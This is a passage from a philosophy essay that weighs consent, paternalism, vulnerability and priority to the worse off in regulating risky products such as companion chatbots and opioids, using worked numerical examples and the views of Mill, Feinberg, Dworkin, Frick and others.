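*Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) explains a similar worry that Scanlon once had. A rule that picked a few people at random for dangerous medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects, because everyone could benefit from the research. Both examples are serious problems for Frick, but in each of them somebody forces the danger on the victims, whereas a chatbot user can decline. That weakens the objection considerably, provided the user can choose freely.

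Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, criticise relying on prospects for a different reason. Two children, Adam and Bill, are about to go blind. One medicine would leave both with moderately poor sight, worth 0.8 each. The other would give one child perfect sight (1) and leave the other with very poor sight (0.65), but nobody knows which child would get which result. The second medicine offers each child better prospects, with an average of 0.825. But a person who cares especially about whoever ends up worst off would choose the first medicine if they knew which child would lose under the second, whether it was Adam or Bill. Since the missing information couldn't change their decision, they should choose the first medicine now.

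By the same reasoning, a regulator who would refuse access after seeing the names of the 50 users, whoever they were, should refuse it today. This assumes that the regulator must let in everyone or no one. If the regulator really had a list of names, it would be sensible to keep out only those 50.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve concede that someone acting as each person's agent may have good reason to base decisions on that person's prospects. This helps explain why a doctor and a regulator might properly reach different decisions about the same drug. The doctor acts for one patient at a time, while the regulator is also responsible for how benefits and harms are distributed across the population.

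Judging by outcomes, however, seems to forbid too much. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of severe injury from falling debris, about ten of them will be injured. Each injury is worse than any one passenger's loss from staying at home, so flying would have to stop. Barbara Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011) that rules for ordinary risky activities can't avoid letting small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one. Her claim is hard to deny for a product with millions of users.

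Endörfer proposes compensating the victims. If $500,000 would fully make up for an injury, paying it to each victim makes flying acceptable even when judged by outcomes. Someone who looks only at prospects has no reason to prefer this to paying everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance, which has the same expected value. But it would be callous to tell a farmer who has lost an arm that the 50 cents was his compensation.

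In the chatbot example, fully compensating the 50 would take 4,500 units. The other 950 could give up that much and still each be about 5 units better off. A company could do part of this by paying for treatment when a user is harmed. But nothing compensates someone who has died, and people can rarely prove that a chatbot caused a particular breakdown.

The two approaches conflict mainly over products that bring many people a modest benefit and ruin the lives of a few, as companion chatbots may. They need not conflict when the harms on both sides are equally serious. A blood thinner causes some fatal bleeds, but without it other patients would die of strokes. The strongest objections to using it and to withholding it are equally serious, so Scanlon lets the greater number decide.

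Followers of both approaches should also want to know who is at risk when finding out costs little. Suppose the average risk is 5%, but 200 users face a 21% risk and 800 face a 1% risk. Each user in the first group expects to lose 11 units, and each in the second expects to gain 9. Once the company knows this, even Frick's approach no longer supports access for everyone, because the first group's objection to access (11 units) is stronger than the second group's objection to being denied it (9 units). A company might therefore prefer not to find out, but Frick argues that ignorance excuses a decision only when finding out would cost more than one could reasonably be expected to spend.

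A deeper difficulty is that a person's prospects depend on how we describe that person. The same man might be "a user" with a 5% risk and "a depressed man who lives alone" with a 21% risk. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle of choosing what is better in expectation for each person is not completely defined.

Judging by prospects can favour the few people at highest risk over the greater number. In the earlier example of a million users, a detector would prevent at most 135 harms and a safer design about 230. But the detector would cut the risk of each person in danger by about 9 percentage points, while the design would cut an ordinary user's risk by only 0.02 points. On Frick's approach, the person in danger has the stronger claim, so the company should choose the detector even though about 95 more people would be harmed. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism,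 and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that this approach fits common intuitions in many, though perhaps not all, such cases. Frick accepts that other moral principles must take precedence when there are enough extra deaths.

### What consent can settle

If each user can decide whether the risk is worth taking, a regulator may not need to decide for them. The usual objection to overriding their decision is that doing so is paternalistic, because it interferes with someone's choice for their own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce adults only to prevent harm to others. He thought a passer-by may pull a man back from a bridge that is certain to collapse if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only dangerous, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide. Mill made exceptions for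 children and for anyone delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

Mill also discussed poisons, which have both useful and criminal purposes. He accepted warning labels and a register of buyers, but objected to always requiring a doctor's certificate because that would make poisons expensive for legitimate users and sometimes impossible to get. Prescription rules for opioids go further than Mill would have allowed.

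Joel Feinberg, the most influential later defender of Mill's position, distinguished soft from hard paternalism. A soft paternalist interferes only when a person's choice isn't substantially voluntary, for example because they are confused or misinformed. A hard paternalist will sometimes stop a calm, well-informed adult too. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that Feinberg rejected the hard version but thought that preventing harm from a choice that isn't voluntary enough is always a good reason for a legal prohibition.

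Even a hard paternalist would struggle to justify refusing access at a 5% risk. Each user expects to be better off with the chatbot, so a regulator has to argue instead that the rule protects the 50 at the expense of the 950. In *Paternalism*, Dworkin calls paternalism "impure" when it restricts people other than those it protects. His example is a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect smokers.

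Vulnerability alone doesn't make a person unable to choose. The woman with back pain is depressed, but she may understand the risks of opioids better than most people do. Doctors usually assess capacity for one decision at a time, asking whether the patient can understand the information, see how it applies to them, reason about it and communicate a choice.

A crisis can take away some of those abilities for a few hours. According to *Mill versus Paternalism*, Feinberg allowed the state to step in temporarily to find out whether a choice is voluntary. For a chatbot, that would justify a pause, a direct question or an offer to call someone. It wouldn't justify closing the account for good, because the man may be able to decide for himself by morning. Feinberg also required a choice to be more fully voluntary when the possible harm was more serious or harder to reverse, so a request for another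 hour of conversation needs much less scrutiny than a question about lethal doses.

A crisis can also distort a decision to *stop*. A patient in despair might throw away her opioids and go into withdrawal, or a man might delete his AI companion at 3 a.m. and badly miss it the next day. A company that asks users to wait before a risky choice should also give them time to undo a decision to stop.

### Limits that people set for themselves

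Dworkin argues that some restrictions are justified because people would sensibly agree to them in advance. In Homer's *Odyssey*, for example, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells them to ignore his later orders.

The man with the chatbot could do something similar on a quiet afternoon by setting an 11 p.m. cutoff. If the cutoff reduced his benefit by 2 units and halved his risk, like the safer version in the worked example, it would raise his net benefit from 5 to 5.5 at a 5% risk. A user with a risk of only 2% would lose slightly from the cutoff and could leave it off. Limits that people choose for themselves can therefore suit them better than a uniform rule, if they have a rough idea of their own risk. The company could let users tighten a limit immediately but make them wait a day to loosen it, so that the limit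 still works when they are most tempted.

It isn't obvious, however, that the limit the man set on Sunday afternoon should always override what he wants at night. He may have had terrible news he couldn't foresee, and the limit could shut him out of the only conversation available. Mill thought people couldn't validly sell themselves into slavery, because freedom doesn't include a right to give it up entirely. A self-imposed limit should likewise have an expiry date and an exception for emergencies.

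The user also has to be free to refuse. Many American clinics ask opioid patients to sign agreements that restrict how they get and use the drug. These agreements may be reasonable, but a patient who would lose the prescription by refusing chooses less freely than Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast.

### Rules that cost most people little

A legislature can't ask everyone to design their own rule. Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, propose "asymmetric paternalism", which favours rules that greatly help people who make mistakes and do little harm to everyone else. For example, employers can enrol workers in a pension unless they opt out, which is easy for a worker who has planned carefully. A law can also give customers a few days to cancel a purchase from a door-to-door seller.

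If *e* is the share of people who make the mistake, *B* the rule's net benefit to each of them, *C* its cost to each other person and *I* the cost per person of running it, then, ignoring effects on companies' profits, the rule is worthwhile when

*eB* − (1 − *e*)*C* − *I* > 0.

Suppose a rule ends every emotional conversation with a chatbot after half an hour. Of 1,000 users, 100 are isolated and tend to talk for too long. The rule spares each of them 6 units of harm and leaves each of the other 900 worse off by 0.1 units. Counting only these effects, it does 600 units of good and 90 units of damage, and would be an ideal case for asymmetric paternalism. If it also takes 9 units of comfort from each isolated user, the net benefit to each of them, *B*, is −3, and the rule does 390 units of damage overall.

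The formula still gives the right answer with the right value of *B*, but the approach is attractive because regulators usually don't have to estimate *B* precisely. When a rule places almost no burden on other people, regulators only need to know that it helps those who make mistakes. With high-benefit, high-risk users, the dispute is about whether the rule helps them at all.

Letting people opt out doesn't fully solve this problem. Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* says that supporters of mild interventions assume people who reject them may have good reasons. An isolated user who switches off a time limit may well have one, but may also be the user most likely to become dependent. Korobkin's *Libertarian Welfarism* (2009) says of compulsory rules that even an all-knowing official who had to apply one rule to everyone would harm many people while helping others.

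### Vulnerability and the duty to protect

Some philosophers base duties on vulnerability rather than on choice. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argued that we have special duties towards people whose interests depend heavily on what we do. A parent has such duties to a child, and a doctor to a patient, whether or not anyone signed an agreement. On this account, a company's responsibility grows as its users come to depend on it. But Goodin's principle doesn't by itself require the company to restrict access, because a dependent user is vulnerable both to what the chatbot does and to losing it.

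Florencia Luna objects to labelling whole groups as vulnerable and instead describes vulnerability as layers, which a person can acquire or lose and which cause harm only under certain conditions. The man with the chatbot has one layer because he lives alone, another because he is depressed and perhaps a third because he has little money. A layer can also set off others. If he lost his job, for instance, he might then lose his health insurance and his therapist. Luna would have a company look for the conditions that trigger the harm and deal first with the layers that can set off others. That might mean changing how the chatbot responds at 2 a.m. but not during the rest of the day.

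In *Beyond "Vulnerable Populations"*, Zou, Simko and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern about labels in technology research, criticising their field for identifying particular populations as vulnerable and then studying each one separately. A company that protected only under-18s and people with a diagnosis would miss a recently bereaved adult with no diagnosis.

Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2013), in *Vulnerability*, distinguish vulnerabilities by their source. Some are inherent in being human, such as the need for food and company. Others are situational, such as those caused by losing a job. A third kind, which they call pathogenic, includes vulnerability caused by attempts to protect people. Forced tapers can create this kind of vulnerability, and so can age limits that lead teenagers to register as adults.

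### How research ethics moved from exclusion to safeguards

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) found that writers on bioethics usually associate vulnerability with a risk of harm or exploitation and a limited capacity to make one's own decisions. If these were the only considerations, the obvious way to protect vulnerable people would be to exclude them from medical trials.

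In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration advised companies to exclude most women who could become pregnant from early drug trials. The agency had good reason to be careful, because the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Women still took the drugs once they were on sale. The policy protected them during trials, when researchers would have watched for side effects, but left them to take the drugs later with less evidence and much less monitoring.

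The agency dropped this advice in 1993. That year, Congress required trials funded by the National Institutes of Health to include women and members of ethnic minorities. Large trials also had to be able to show whether a treatment affected these groups differently, an early form of differential-impact evaluation.

Under American rules for government-funded research, children may take part in a trial with more than minimal risk if it could benefit them directly, the expected benefit justifies the risk, and the balance of benefit and risk is at least as good as that of the available alternatives. Parents must normally give permission, and a child who is old enough must usually agree. This is close to a net-benefit test for the child who bears the risk, with added protections. The World Medical Association went further in the 2024 version of its Declaration of Helsinki by telling researchers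 to weigh the harms of excluding vulnerable people against the harms of including them.

*Enriching the concept of vulnerability in research ethics* (Racine and Bracken-Roche, 2018) examines a case that closely resembles the opioid and chatbot problems. In trials of deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in the brains of people whose depression hasn't responded to treatment. These patients may gain a lot and have few alternatives, but desperation could lead them to underestimate the risks of surgery. An ethics board could require somebody outside the research team to check that each patient understands the risks, and could have independent monitors stop the trial if too many patients got worse. Patients could then take part without relying entirely on their own judgement.

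The chatbot trials described earlier recruited few severely lonely people, and researchers commonly exclude people at high risk of suicide from trials of treatments for depression. Such people still use chatbots at home. A trial that admitted them, with a clinician on call and clear rules for stopping, would probably be safer for them than using the same chatbot alone, and could show whether they benefit.

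But the comparison doesn't justify unrestricted access. A trial participant has given specific consent and has monitors who watch for harm and don't profit from keeping them in the trial. An ordinary customer usually has neither protection. The research-ethics argument for including vulnerable people depends on safeguards, so a company that offers only access can't rely on it.

### Priority to the worse off can favour either side

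Many people think that helping someone matters more the worse off that person is. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) applies this idea to uncertain cases. One of two strangers is very badly off, at level 10, and the other is very well off, at level 80, but nobody knows which is which. One act would raise the badly-off person to 20, and the other would raise the well-off person to 91. The second act offers each stranger slightly better prospects (an average of 50.5 rather than 50). Parfit would still choose the first, because it helps whoever is worse off.

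High-need chatbot users are already worse off than most people, so this view seems to favour giving them access to something that helps them. But the 50 who have breakdowns will end up worse off still. Suppose a regulator counts each unit they lose as *w* times as important as a unit gained by the other 950. Access then does more good than harm only when

9,500 > 4,500*w*,

which means when *w* is below about 2.1. With a weight of 1.5, the regulator should allow access, and with a weight of 3, refuse it. Two people who both give priority to the worse off can therefore disagree about the policy while agreeing on every fact.

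The answer also depends on who would be worst off without the product. Suppose the chatbot causes 50 breakdowns but prevents 60 equally bad ones that other users would have had. Refusing access would then leave more people in the worst position, so even giving the worst off a very large weight would favour access. Likewise, a patient in severe pain on a high dose of opioids may already be among the worst off, and a forced taper could make their life even worse.

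Giving priority to bad outcomes can seem wrong when only one person is involved. A doctor who gave extra weight to a patient's possible breakdown might refuse her a gamble that was good for her overall, even though nobody else was competing for the benefit. *In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter, 2012) replies that giving priority to the worse off is a plausible response to the fact that people lead separate lives, but concedes that it may overlook the unity of a single life. This gives doctors a good reason to rely mainly on the patient's own prospects, and regulators a good reason to look more closely at who ends up worst off.

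### Whether consent excuses the seller

A user's consent can make it wrong to stop him from using a product, but it may not justify selling it to him on whatever terms the seller likes. Mill, for example, thought adults should be free to drink, but that restricting sellers of alcohol and requiring guarantees from them was justified because they profit when customers drink too much.

Consent excuses a seller only for risks the buyer understood. In 2007 a company affiliated with Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misleadingly marketing the drug as less addictive than other painkillers. Patients who agreed to take it after hearing those claims hadn't agreed to the risk they actually ran. In *Paternalism and Psychology*, Glaeser (2006) cites substantial evidence that sellers can manipulate what people believe, but he opposes most paternalism, partly because companies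 can manipulate officials too. That is a good reason to be wary of trusting regulators, but it doesn't excuse sellers who mislead buyers.

Consent also weakens as a user becomes dependent. The man may have signed up out of curiosity, when leaving would have been easy, and a year later find it painful to stop. *Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers, and Susan Dodds (editors), Vulnerability* reviews an essay in which Dodds treats dependency as a form of vulnerability that calls for care. If the company encouraged his dependence by making its chatbot plead with him to stay, it can't excuse itself by pointing out that he keeps coming back. It should check whether he still wants the arrangement, and make leaving easy.

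The company also decides which risks are on offer. Endörfer quotes a principle from the philosopher Yunmeng Cai that people can reasonably reject a risk when a less risky option would bring a similar benefit. At a 5% risk, the safer version in the worked example is slightly better for each user than the open one, and it would prevent about 25 of the 50 breakdowns. If the company has such a version but withholds it because attached users cancel less often, the user's consent to the open version doesn't excuse the avoidable risk, because he was never offered the safer one.

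A sale can be unfair even when the buyer agrees to it and gains from it. At a 5% risk, the man is still 5 units better off with the open version than with nothing, so a ban would punish the company but also leave him worse off. He would be better off if a regulator made the company offer the safer version or pay for the care of users it harms. The company would also owe him reasonable notice and help with the transition if it later withdrew a chatbot it had encouraged him to depend on.
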